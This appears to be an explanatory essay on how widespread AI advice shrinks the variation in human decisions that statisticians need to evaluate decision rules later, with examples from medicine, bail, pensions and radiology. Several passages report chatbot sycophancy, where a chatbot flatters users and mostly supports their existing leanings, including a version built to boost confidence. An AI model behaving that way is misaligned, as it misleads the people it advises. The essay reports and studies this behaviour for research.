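# How widespread AI advice erodes the natural variation needed to evaluate it later

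## Why judging a decision rule later requires that people decided differently

A decision rule is any procedure that turns what someone knows about a case into an action, such as treating a patient or refusing a loan. Doctors, judges and loan officers have their own rules, mostly unwritten, and many now also use software that predicts an outcome or recommends an action. People often ask only afterwards whether the advice helped. By then, they have a record of the action taken in each past case and its outcome.

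Records of past decisions can be used to judge a decision rule only if they contain comparison cases. A hospital that wants to know whether its patients on treatment A would have done better on treatment B needs comparable patients who got B. Such patients have usually been easy to find, because doctors train in different places, have different habits and disagree. These differences in what decision-makers do in comparable cases are called action variation. There may be less of it if many people follow the same AI advice, though the evidence on how much less is uneven. The statistical reasons why the loss would matter are older than modern AI and fairly well settled.

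### Estimating the value of a rule from old records

Take one patient and the two treatments. There is an outcome the patient would have on A and an outcome the patient would have on B, and only one of them will ever happen. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, define the value of a treatment rule as the average outcome if the rule chose for everybody:

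V(π) = E[ Y(π(X)) ]

X stands for the recorded facts about a patient, π(X) for the action the rule π picks given those facts, Y(π(X)) for the outcome that would follow from that action, and E for the average over all patients. The file lacks Y(π(X)) for every patient who received a different action.

Off-policy evaluation deals with this gap by estimating the value of one rule from records made under another. The rule behind the records is the logging policy. It may be a program, or just the combined habits of forty doctors. Write λ(a | x) for the probability that the logging policy took action a in a case with recorded facts x; this probability is the propensity. Write π(a | x) for the probability that the new rule would take that action, which is 1 or 0 if the rule leaves nothing to chance. The standard inverse-propensity estimator, which Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy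 evaluation beyond overlap*, take as their starting point, is then

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Yᵢ × π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / λ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

where n is the number of records, the sum runs over all of them, and Xᵢ, Aᵢ and Yᵢ are the facts, the action and the outcome in record i. It is an average of outcomes in which each record counts for more if the new rule would take that action more often than the old one did.

Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded characteristics. Their doctors gave treatment B to 20 of them and treatment A to the other 80, while the new rule would give B to 60% of such patients. Each B record gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each A record gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The 20 B records then count as 60 patients and the 80 A records as 40, which is the mix of treatments the new rule would have produced.

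This works only if the doctors gave B to at least some patients of the kind in question. If they never did, λ(B | x) is 0, the weight would have to be infinite, and there is no record to attach it to. Overlap, or positivity, is the condition that excludes this: λ(a | x) must be above 0 wherever π(a | x) is. An analyst can instead fit a model of outcomes and let it predict how these patients would have fared on B. Khan and colleagues object that this needs a strong assumption which nobody can verify, namely that the model extrapolates correctly from patients who got B to patients who never did. (Weaker assumptions can at least put bounds on the answer.)

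Even propensities above zero can make an estimate unreliable if they are small, because the estimate then depends on a few heavily weighted records and varies widely from one sample to the next. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), a survey of software that makes recommendations in dialogue with its users, warns of high variance whenever the new rule differs greatly from the logged one. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

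### Ten thousand patients

Suppose 10,000 patients are alike in everything that matters, and their doctors are split between treatments A and B, so half of the patients receive each. To evaluate the rule "always give B", an analyst gives every A record a weight of 0 and every B record a weight of 2. The estimate is then the event rate among the 5,000 patients who received B. Later, an AI system starts to recommend A for such patients, the doctors mostly follow its advice, and only 2% of the next 10,000 patients receive B. The same evaluation now rests on 200 records, each with a weight of 50.

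If 30% of patients on B have an event such as readmission, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / m), where m is the number of B records.

| Share of patients on B | Records that inform "always give B" | Weight of each record | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | ±1.3 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | ±2.8 |
| 2% | 200 | 50 | ±6.4 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | no estimate |

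The 9,800 records on A help little. They give a precise event rate for A, but if that rate is also near 30%, the margin for the difference between the treatments is still about 6.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small group on B. With 2% on B, the hospital would need 250,000 patients to get back to the margin it used to have with 10,000.

Most care involves a series of decisions, and the number of records that match a rule shrinks with each one. If a rule prescribes an action on each of five days, and doctors' choices agree with it half the time on each day independently, only about 3% of patients will be treated according to the rule on all five days. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) counts, at each step, the patients whose history so far fits the strategy, and then how many of them also have a next decision that fits. It combines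 these counts with an effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. A high rate of agreement among the few remaining patients isn't reassuring by itself, because selection may have produced it.

The stroke-research primer *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* distinguishes treatments that some patients cannot receive from treatments that they happened not to receive. Both leave gaps in the records, but collecting more records under the same practice fills only the second kind. For example, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke generally do not get clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines, so more records made under those guidelines will not fill that gap. AI advice could produce either kind of gap. Waiting for more records may be enough if staff sometimes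 override the advice, but it will not help if they always follow it.

Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* that when a well-specified model accurately predicts from the record who got which treatment, this is evidence of low overlap, although accurate prediction is usually the aim in machine learning. Gutman and colleagues advise against building treatment recommenders from records where clear guidelines already settle the choice, because almost no patients will have been treated against the guideline. Where guidelines are missing, clinicians differ, so similar patients get different treatments. AI advice resembles a very detailed guideline because the software computes its recommendations largely from recorded data. The more closely people follow them, the better the record predicts what they did.

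### Who the exceptions are

The margins in the table are correct only if the last 200 patients on B are a random draw, which they probably are not. A doctor who gives B despite a recommendation for A usually has a reason, often some fact about the patient that also affects the outcome. This creates a bias called confounding, which an analyst can remove by comparing patients who share that fact, but only if the file contains it.

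Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 patients have a frailty that doctors notice but nobody records. Their event rate is 60% on either treatment, against 30% for everyone else, and doctors give all 100 of them B. If every patient got B, the event rate would be 30.3%. When half of all patients get B, the group includes the 100 frail patients and 4,900 others, and its recorded event rate is 30.6%, which is 0.3 points too high. When doctors still give B to all 100 frail patients but to only 100 others, the recorded rate rises to 45%. That is nearly 15 points too high, an error about twice the statistical margin.

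A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) sets out, splits errors of this sort into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In the example, f is the share of patients on B, σ is the spread of outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between getting B and having the event. The middle factor is 1 when f is 50% and 7 when f is 2%, so the same degree of selection produces seven times the error. For the frail patients, the correlation also rises about sevenfold, so the error grows from 0.3 points to nearly 15. Gutman and colleagues stress that a larger sample does not reduce the uncertainty from hidden confounders, and no test on the data can show that hidden confounders are absent.

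*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) shows a related problem: adjusting for a variable that influences treatment, but has no other connection with the outcome, can increase bias. In a linear model with some hidden confounding, the adjustment multiplies the bias by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the strength of the variable's effect on treatment and all variables are scaled to a variance of one. The bias grows by a third when c = 0.5 and more than fivefold when c = 0.9. This happens because the adjustment removes treatment differences that are unrelated to the hidden cause, so the hidden cause accounts for a larger share of the differences that remain. An AI recommendation could act as such a variable. When an analyst compares patients who had the same recommendation but different treatments, something other than the recommendation led to the difference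 in treatment.

Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) extend the result well beyond linear models in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, but Pearl also gives non-linear cases in which the adjustment reduces bias. A recommendation usually reflects the patient's prognosis too, so adjusting for it removes some confounding even as it amplifies the rest. Some exceptions also have no medical reason. If the 200 patients got B because the software was down one Tuesday, their event rate is a noisy but unbiased estimate. Whether confounding gets worse as variation shrinks therefore depends on why the exceptions happened, which files seldom record.

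Cardiology offers an example of near-uniform practice that didn't involve AI. Beta blockers, which slow the heart, have been routine after heart attacks since the 1980s, according to *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes*. Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, used Swedish registers to test the practice in patients from 2010 to 2017. Of 10,926 eligible people, only 1,198 had not received the drug. To treat those 1,198 as comparable with the rest, the researchers had to assume that prescribing was random after adjustment for some forty recorded characteristics, including the hospital, the patient's age and details of the electrocardiogram. They ran the analysis before the results of REDUCE-AMI, a randomised trial on the same question, were known, so that the trial could serve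 as a check.

### Borrowing the differences between doctors and judges

Researchers can also use variation in actions directly to get around hidden confounding. In a natural experiment, who receives which action is close to random. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains a popular version in which a coin flip assigns each patent application to one of two examiners, one more lenient than the other. Firms that win patents tend to be stronger, so comparing them with firms that lose is misleading. The coin flip, however, is unrelated to a firm's strength. Suppose the lenient examiner grants 60% of applications and the strict one 40%, and firms assigned to the lenient examiner go on to file 0.4 more applications on average. The flip changed the decision for a fifth of the firms, so for those firms a patent led to 0.4/0.2 = 2 further applications.

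The method requires that the examiner affect the firm only through the decision. In its standard form, it also requires that the tough examiner never grant an application that the soft one would refuse. Even then, it provides evidence only about applications that the two examiners would decide differently. If two decision-makers consult the same model and come to decide alike, no such cases remain, and the gap between their approval rates disappears too.

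Differences in doctors' prescribing habits can serve the same purpose as differences between examiners. *The effects of prescribing varenicline on two‐year health outcomes* compares varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, with nicotine replacement, and measures each doctor's preference from their previous seven prescriptions for either treatment. Doctors who had given varenicline to their last patient were 24.5% more likely to give it to the next. The actual prescriptions were more strongly linked to possible confounders than the doctors' preferences were, which is a reason to rely on the preferences instead.

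The price is precision. For a study that sorts patients by their doctor's preference, the formula that Walker, Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Power calculator for instrumental variable analysis in pharmacoepidemiology*, derive comes down to

variance of the estimated effect ≈ σ² / (n × q × (1 − q) × d²)

where σ² is the variance in outcomes that treatment leaves unexplained, n the number of patients, q the share who see a doctor inclined to the drug, and d the difference in treatment rates between the two groups of patients. The difference enters squared. If shared advice narrows it from 20 percentage points to 5, the same precision takes sixteen times the data, or 160,000 patients where 10,000 used to do. In one set of calculations by Walker and colleagues with 10,000 patients, the chance of detecting a real effect is 74.7% when the treatment rates differ by about 44 points and 6.6% when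 they differ by about 6. A test that flagged effects at random 5% of the time would do nearly as well.

Such studies need large samples even before anyone's habits converge. *Sample size and power calculations in Mendelian randomization* gives a rule of thumb that the required sample is that of an ordinary comparison divided by the squared correlation between the chance factor and the treatment. Suppose the chance factor is which of two equally busy doctors a patient sees. If the doctors treat 60% and 40% of their patients, the correlation is 0.2 and the study needs 25 times the ordinary sample. If they treat 52.5% and 47.5%, the correlation is 0.05 and it needs 400 times the ordinary sample. In a simulation reported in *Assessing causal treatment effect estimation when using large observational datasets*, a weak natural experiment had only 66% power with 200,000 people.

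Central advice can also supply a natural experiment when it changes over time. Norway holds a yearly price tender for biologic drugs and instructs doctors to start patients on the cheapest one unless there are strong reasons against it. Kazemi, Kristianslund and colleagues (2026), in *A head-to-head comparison of TNF-α inhibitors as the first biologic treatment*, used the changing price ranking to compare five drugs among 1,446 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Within any one year, patients on a more expensive drug are a selected group, and the likely reasons, such as distance to the hospital or the doctor's preferences, are mostly missing from the data. But the recommended drug changes from year to year with the tender, which has little to do with who falls ill. Advice that stayed the same for years would not have provided this variation. Even with it, only five of the ten possible comparisons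 were reliable enough to make. The main analysis left out adalimumab because the ranking gave too little variation for it, and the margins of error were wide enough that the researchers asked for a randomised trial.

### Three questions about advice

How much variation an evaluator needs, and of what sort, depends on the question.

Testing whether advice beats no advice requires people who decide without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomized whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw an algorithmic risk assessment before deciding on cash bail. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the assessment and 24.5% of cases with it. The rate of wrong decisions did not change. Because the cases with advice were chosen at random, the comparison would have been valid even if the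 judge had followed every recommendation shown.

It is harder to determine whether other advice would be better, because the decisions themselves must vary. *Triage Score* (2026) gives a method for estimating the value of any decision rule, including rules that nobody has used. The method has its own positivity condition, which requires decisions to vary within each group of cases that received the same advice and within the group that received none. If the Wisconsin judge had followed every recommendation, no decision in the advised cases would have differed from the advice, and the evidence on other rules would have had to come from the unadvised cases alone.

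Accuracy is the easiest of the three to check because it takes only predictions and outcomes, but it doesn't settle the other two. A score can predict deaths well without changing anyone's care. Yet *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) reports that most clinical risk models go into use on predictive accuracy alone, and that more than 90% of the AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration lack prospective surveillance. Even accuracy checks can mislead after deployment, because a hospital that acts on a warning may prevent the event that would have confirmed it, and a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

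### What goes missing, and when that is acceptable

Widespread advice can therefore make evaluation harder in four ways. Fewer people receive the alternative action, so the margins of error widen. Those who still receive it are a more selected group, which shifts the estimate. The advice may also alter the outcomes used to check it, and there may be nobody left who works unaided.

These problems need different fixes. Collecting more records narrows the margins of error but doesn't help with the other problems. Withholding the advice from a random group restores a baseline of unaided decisions, with whatever variety those decisions still show, but everyone who gets the advice may keep choosing treatment A. Randomly varying the recommendation means some advised patients get treatment B, but the hospital still has no one deciding without advice.

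Variation is not good in itself, since some of it is error. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu in which differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency. A tool that raised the weaker radiologists to the level of the better ones would spoil part of a natural experiment, but patients would be better off. In the 10,000-patient example, if the event rate is 25% on A and 30% on B, the advice moves 4,800 patients to the better treatment and spares 240 of them the event. Few hospitals would give up that benefit for a more precise estimate. Khan and colleagues also accept that a policy of taking every action at random would be best for evaluation but can be ruled out in high-stakes settings on ethical or financial grounds.

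Gutman and colleagues add that patients whom everyone treats alike are typically those for whom clinicians need no recommendation. That is reasonable when the agreement rests on evidence that still applies. For beta blockers, it rested on trials that predated statins and modern procedures for reopening arteries, and doctors kept prescribing the drugs for decades before they were tested again in new randomised trials. According to *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*, the new trials largely show no benefit for patients with preserved heart function, and their results differ because of their designs and populations.

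Suppose instead that the AI system in the example recommends the worse treatment, and the event rate is 30% on A and 25% on B. The advice now causes 240 extra events among the same 4,800 patients. With only 200 patients left on B, the margin of error for the difference between the treatments is about 6 points, which is wider than the 5-point difference the hospital would need to detect.

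## Experiments on whether AI advice makes people choose alike

The hospital example assumed that doctors all received the same advice and that nearly all of them followed it, so the share of patients on treatment B fell from 50% to 2%. But AI advice may not make people more alike. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with what they already think. Someone inclined to save might come away wanting to save even more, and someone inclined to spend might want to spend more. Such advice would increase the differences between people, which would help a later evaluator even if it served the users badly.

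### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on 1,510 US adults. Each participant worked through ten of thirty decision problems, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After reading a problem, participants said which of two directions they were leaning in. They then either decided right away or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either a standard version or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The study randomly assigned one of these three conditions to each task, and every participant went through all three. The default opening message to the chatbot stated the user's leaning.

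The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. Without a chat, the average choices of those leaning up (towards investing more, say) and those leaning down were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat, the first group chose 0.11 standard deviations lower and the second 0.10 higher, so the gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth. Convergence was at least marginally significant in ten of the thirty tasks. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed marginally significant divergence, and one such result in thirty could easily be chance.

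Few of the experts surveyed had expected this. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would make people's choices differ more. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy, and this may have encouraged that answer.

Part of the effect may be mechanical, because three of the tasks offered only two options, and in such tasks even random changes of mind bring the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' confidence instead of their choices for those three tasks, the overall narrowing fell to about 0.14 standard deviations.

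With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without any chat. Sycophancy therefore works against convergence, but in the ordinary chatbot it was outweighed by something else, which Conlon and Schwardmann think was information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, and opposite-leaning users converged more after conversations in which it stated more facts, though the link with facts is only a correlation. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right, some of the lost variation was error, and the participants were better off without it.

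### A narrower gap can leave variation intact

The experiment measures the distance between two group averages. Overlap depends on something else: whether people facing the same kind of case still do different things. A standard identity connects the gap to the total variation:

total variance = average variance within the groups + p(1 − p) × gap²

Here p is the share of people leaning up. Suppose the total variance without a chat is 1 and half of the participants lean each way, which is roughly true of most of the tasks. A gap of 1.03 then contributes 0.26 of the variance, and the other 0.74 is variation among people who lean the same way. After a chat, the gap of 0.81 contributes 0.16, so the total variance would fall by about 10% if nothing else changed. But variation within the groups can also change. A rise of about 13% in that variation would cancel the loss, and a fall would add to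 it.

For a yes-or-no decision, the gap between two groups' choices can shrink without any loss of overlap. Suppose half of all doctors give treatment B to 75% of their patients and the other half give it to 25%, and advice then moves these rates to 70% and 30%. The gap has shrunk by a fifth, but half of all patients still get B, and each group of doctors has become less predictable. However, a natural experiment that compares the two groups would need about 1.6 times as many patients, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

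### How far people follow advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured compliance more directly. In spring 2024 they asked 400 employed South Korean adults to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Half of the participants then saw a portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo and half saw one from GPT-4o, both OpenAI models, and all of them could revise their choice. The two models had the same information about the products, but GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 30% of the money into one very risky fund and GPT-4o recommended 5%.

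About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice they received, typically about halfway. Counting people who changed nothing as zero, the average participant moved 41% of the way.

Some participants resisted the recommendation because they misjudged their own portfolios. Although 27% of participants believed that their original choice had a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, this was true for only 3% of participants. Those who wrongly believed it moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But participants reported these beliefs after deciding, so some may have been justifying their decision.

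The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much more alike the advice made the portfolios. It does suggest a more realistic level of compliance than the hospital example assumed. Suppose again that doctors would split 10,000 comparable patients evenly between A and B, and that the software always recommends A. In some share of cases, chosen at random, the doctors follow the advice regardless of what they would have chosen themselves, and they decide the rest as before.

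| Share of cases in which doctors adopt the advice | Patients still on B | 95% margin for B, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | ±1.3 |
| 40% | 30% | ±1.6 |
| 80% | 10% | ±2.8 |
| 96% | 2% | ±6.4 |

At 40% compliance, close to the weight the pension savers gave to their advice, an evaluator loses very little precision. Most of the loss occurs when compliance is nearly complete. The table leaves out the bias that selective overrides can cause at any level of compliance.

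### Whether everyone gets the same advice

High compliance removes variation only if the advice is uniform. If half of the hospitals in a region bought a model that recommends treatment A and the other half bought one that recommends treatment B, every doctor could comply and half of the patients would still receive each treatment. This split might serve as a natural experiment if the hospitals and their patients were otherwise similar. In the pension study, participants were randomly assigned a model, and those who saw the riskier recommendation ended up with 13.7 percentage points more of their money in high-risk products.

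Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, removes this source of variation. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a Reuters report from June 2026 that the ChatGPT app had reached 1 billion monthly active users. In their own sample, 68% of participants used AI tools at least weekly, 55% used them for personal advice and 43% for work, though people who take paid online surveys may use AI more than most. Evaluation in medicine depends on how many doctors consult the same model about the same kind of patient, which counts of users do not measure.

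Even a single model may give people different advice. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer as its single recommendation. That answer came up 32 times with GPT-4 Turbo and only 16 times with GPT-4o, so savers who had asked the models themselves would often have received different portfolios.

Conversation can also make a model's advice more varied. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let participants discuss with ChatGPT-5.5 how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. When asked to make the decision directly, the model gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In live conversations, its suggestions averaged £36.70 with a standard deviation of £18.40, slightly more spread out than those of human advisers. Maier and colleagues attribute the difference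 to the model accommodating each user's perspective. Average donations did not differ significantly between people advised by the model, by another person or by no one, but this does not rule out a change in spread.

Evidence from strategic settings is mixed as well. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites one study that found no evidence that AI-mediated bargaining was more homogeneous than bargaining between humans. It also cites a study that reported monoculture in the cryptocurrency market after traders gained access to generative AI.

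### Choices that people hand over

When people let software choose for them, they follow its advice completely. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared the choices of 348 people with those of AI agents acting on their behalf. The participants picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts, and the agents picked the same number. A generic agent received no information about the person, while a personalised agent received a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

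The study measures both distinctiveness and diversity. A person's choices are distinctive when they are unpopular in the wider population, so distinctiveness falls when an agent gives everyone the same popular items. Diversity is the range within one person's own list. The generic agent made choices much less distinctive but increased both the range of topics and what Matz and colleagues call psychological diversity, which is meant to capture differences in the items' psychological appeal. The personalised agent made choices more distinctive than people's own, lowered psychological diversity and left the range of topics about the same.

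In an earlier study in the same paper, GPT-4o chose between pairs of pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed. Both kinds of agent favoured the more popular pages, and the generic agent did so more strongly. The generic agent again raised psychological diversity, but this time it narrowed the range of topics. The personalised agent lowered both kinds of diversity.

Distinctiveness matters more than diversity for later evaluation because it measures differences between people. A varied film list doesn't help an evaluator if everyone has the same one. In the experiment, it also mattered who made the final choice. When ChatGPT only sorted the catalogue and people picked for themselves, their choices were about as distinctive and diverse as when the order was random.

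Personalisation preserves variation across the whole population but does not guarantee overlap, where similar people receive different treatments. Suppose a system recommends treatment A to every patient under 70 and B to everyone else, and doctors always comply. Half of all patients may get each treatment, yet nobody can compare the treatments at any given age without extrapolating. If the system personalises using information the evaluator lacks, such as a private chat history, people with the same recorded facts will still act differently, but comparisons between them may be confounded.

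Programming contests provide field evidence on which choices people leave to AI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, from 2019 to mid-2026. Many programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable, and programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The share of submissions with a seed that used 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 92% in May 2026. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data also became more alike. Overall approaches to the problems did not converge significantly over time, though they were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written code.

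Burtch suggests that programmers tell the assistant which method they want and leave the details to it, so the details converge. Kaggle also rewards being different, which hospitals generally don't. Still, something similar could happen in medicine if doctors kept choosing the drug themselves but accepted the software's default dose. Records could then be used to compare drugs but not doses.

### From paid participants to professionals

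None of these experiments tested professionals making decisions in their own field. Participants played for small sums or made hypothetical choices, usually after a single piece of advice or a few minutes of conversation. Doctors have reason to override the software because they are trained and can examine the patient, but they also have reason to comply because they may have to explain a mistaken override to an employer or a court. The experiments do not show which reason is stronger.

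These experiments also cover a short time, whereas a hospital's software may give the same kind of recommendation every day for years. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend over the ten tasks of a session. However, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by only 0.10 among the rest. If experience with AI explains the difference, convergence could grow as people get used to it, but frequent users may also differ from the rest in other ways.

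The laboratory results are easier to interpret than hospital records because everyone in a given task faced the same decision, so any difference in what they chose was action variation. With hospital records, an evaluator has to work out which patients were comparable. But averages over a few hundred participants reveal little about rare choices, such as whether anyone still gives treatment B to a particular kind of patient once the software advises against it. Simulations, such as one of scientists who share a single AI, depend on an assumption about how far people comply with the advice. Records from practice can show how far they actually do, and among radiologists who worked with a blood-clot detector, disagreement fell over the years.

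## Radiologists and a blood-clot detector over five years

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients but fewer than 10% of those who get the right treatment. When doctors suspect an embolism, they order a CT scan with a dye that turns the blood vessels white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps where a clot blocks the flow. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows this work at eight sites of a large US academic health system. The data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists. The three largest sites introduced an AI clot detector in August and September 2019, and the other five did so between July 2020 and July 2022.

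If the detector finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious spot. If it finds none, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The typical radiologist had already opened the scan in 99.7% of cases when the alert arrived, and finalised the report about nine minutes later. The detector therefore worked more as a second opinion before the radiologist signed the report than as a way to sort the queue.

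On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the detector's flags and 97% of its negative results. They rejected 30% of flags in the first year but 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They diagnosed a clot on 2–3% of unflagged scans throughout.

The fall may partly reflect changes in which hospitals the average covers, because sites joined at different times. It is also hard to reconcile with the share of scans with a diagnosed clot, which stayed near 10% with no discernible change. The detector flagged 10.7% of scans. If it had flagged that share every year, accepting 18 more of every 100 flags would have added nearly 2 diagnoses per 100 scans. Perhaps the detector raised fewer flags later, or the fall was steeper at small sites, which count as much as large ones in a simple average.

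### Fewer disagreements to learn from

Evaluating whether radiologists should accept every flag requires cases in which they rejected one. The detector flagged about 5,700 scans over five years, so 1,000 flags is roughly a year's worth. Rejections fell from 300 to 120 per 1,000 flags, which widens the margin of error on estimates based on them by a factor of √(300/120), or about 1.6.

DOTmed, a trade news site, describes a study by Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and others in which expert reviewers agreed with the radiologist on 85.6% of rejected flags. The other 14% or so were real clots that the detector had flagged correctly. With 300 rejected flags, the 95% margin on that share would be ±4.0 percentage points. With 120, it would be ±6.3, and the hospitals would need 2,500 flagged scans to collect 300 rejections again. A comparison between patients with rejected and accepted flags loses less precision,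 because the accepted group grows from 700 to 880. Its margin widens by a factor of about 1.4.

A 12% rejection rate leaves some overlap, but those rejections may differ in kind from the disagreements that occur without AI. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) ran a clot detector on the scans of 3,316 patients at a Dutch hospital whose radiologists had written their reports without it. Reviewers concluded that the detector found 60 clots the reports had missed and raised only 2 false flags, so it was nearly always right when it flagged a clot that the report did not mention. In the study by Goldberg-Stein and others, radiologists knew the detector's answer, and they were usually right when they disagreed with a flag.

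The hospitals differed, and seeing the detector's output may have swayed the Dutch reviewers. But a difference in this direction is to be expected if alerts make radiologists look again and correct their oversights. The remaining disagreements with the detector are mostly deliberate refusals, which help in assessing its false alarms but are of little use for estimating how many clots radiologists would have overlooked without it.

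### The variation that remained

Some radiologists kept disagreeing with the detector. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis ranked radiologists each year by the share of its flags they rejected. At the 95th percentile, that share fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The 75th and 90th percentiles also fell and partly recovered. Over the same five years, the median dropped from around 20% to zero.

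The small number of flags per radiologist probably exaggerates both extremes. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and so would see about seven flags a year. A radiologist with a 12% chance of rejecting each flag would have a 41% chance of rejecting none of the seven. One who saw only two flags and rejected one would have a rejection rate of 50%.

Differences between groups of radiologists are firmer evidence, though still not strong. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. Rejection also varied with how often radiologists hovered over the alerts to inspect the detector's evidence. Those who hovered over about a quarter of alerts rejected 9% of flags, while those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most often both rejected about 19%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the tool and those who hovered most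 often were vetting it. If so, rejections by the radiologists who bypassed it are closer to unaided diagnoses, and an evaluator might want to analyse them separately.

These differences could support a natural experiment like the one with patent examiners, if scans are assigned to radiologists almost at random. The researchers plan to use them this way.

The staggered rollout is another natural experiment, and it would work even if every radiologist accepted every flag. In early 2020, three sites had the detector and five did not. Comparing how outcomes changed in the two groups removes the influence of anything that affected all the hospitals equally. But the five later sites account for only a quarter of the scans. Many radiologists also worked at more than one site, so some may have used the detector before it reached all of their hospitals. Every site has had the detector since July 2022,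 so no comparison group remains. Even without these problems, the comparison would evaluate the detector as a whole and wouldn't show whether radiologists should reject more or fewer flags.

A simple before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret. Thirty-day mortality was 4.3% among patients scanned before the rollout and 5.1% among those scanned after it. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but this rise is about five times its standard error. The rise is still weak evidence against the detector, because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% and the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic.

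### Diagnoses written with the flag in view

The diagnoses in this study come from signed reports that radiologists wrote with the detector's answer available. Each report therefore contains both the decision to be judged and the diagnosis used to judge it. If a radiologist defers to a false flag, the flag appears correct in the data.

An analyst who treated the radiologists' reports as the truth would find that the share of correct flags had risen from 70% to 88%, and the detector would seem much better even though its core functions stayed the same. The agreement rates describe behaviour well, which is how Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mainly use them, but they do not measure accuracy.

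Other evaluations have the same problem. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared a nodule detector with 650 reports whose authors had full access to its output. *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (2020) proposed that hospitals monitor deployed tools by checking, among other things, whether radiologists agree with them. Such monitoring can detect a failing tool as long as radiologists judge for themselves, but the more they defer to the tool, the less a hospital can learn from a high rate of agreement.

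Later scans of the same patient provide only a partial check. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected a flag on the first scan, both the radiologist and the detector found a clot on the second in 30.8% of cases, and neither did in 65.4%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients, which would give the first figure a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. Radiologists had the detector for the second scan too, and clots can form or dissolve between scans. Even when the radiologist and the detector had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second in only 36% of cases, perhaps because treatment had worked.

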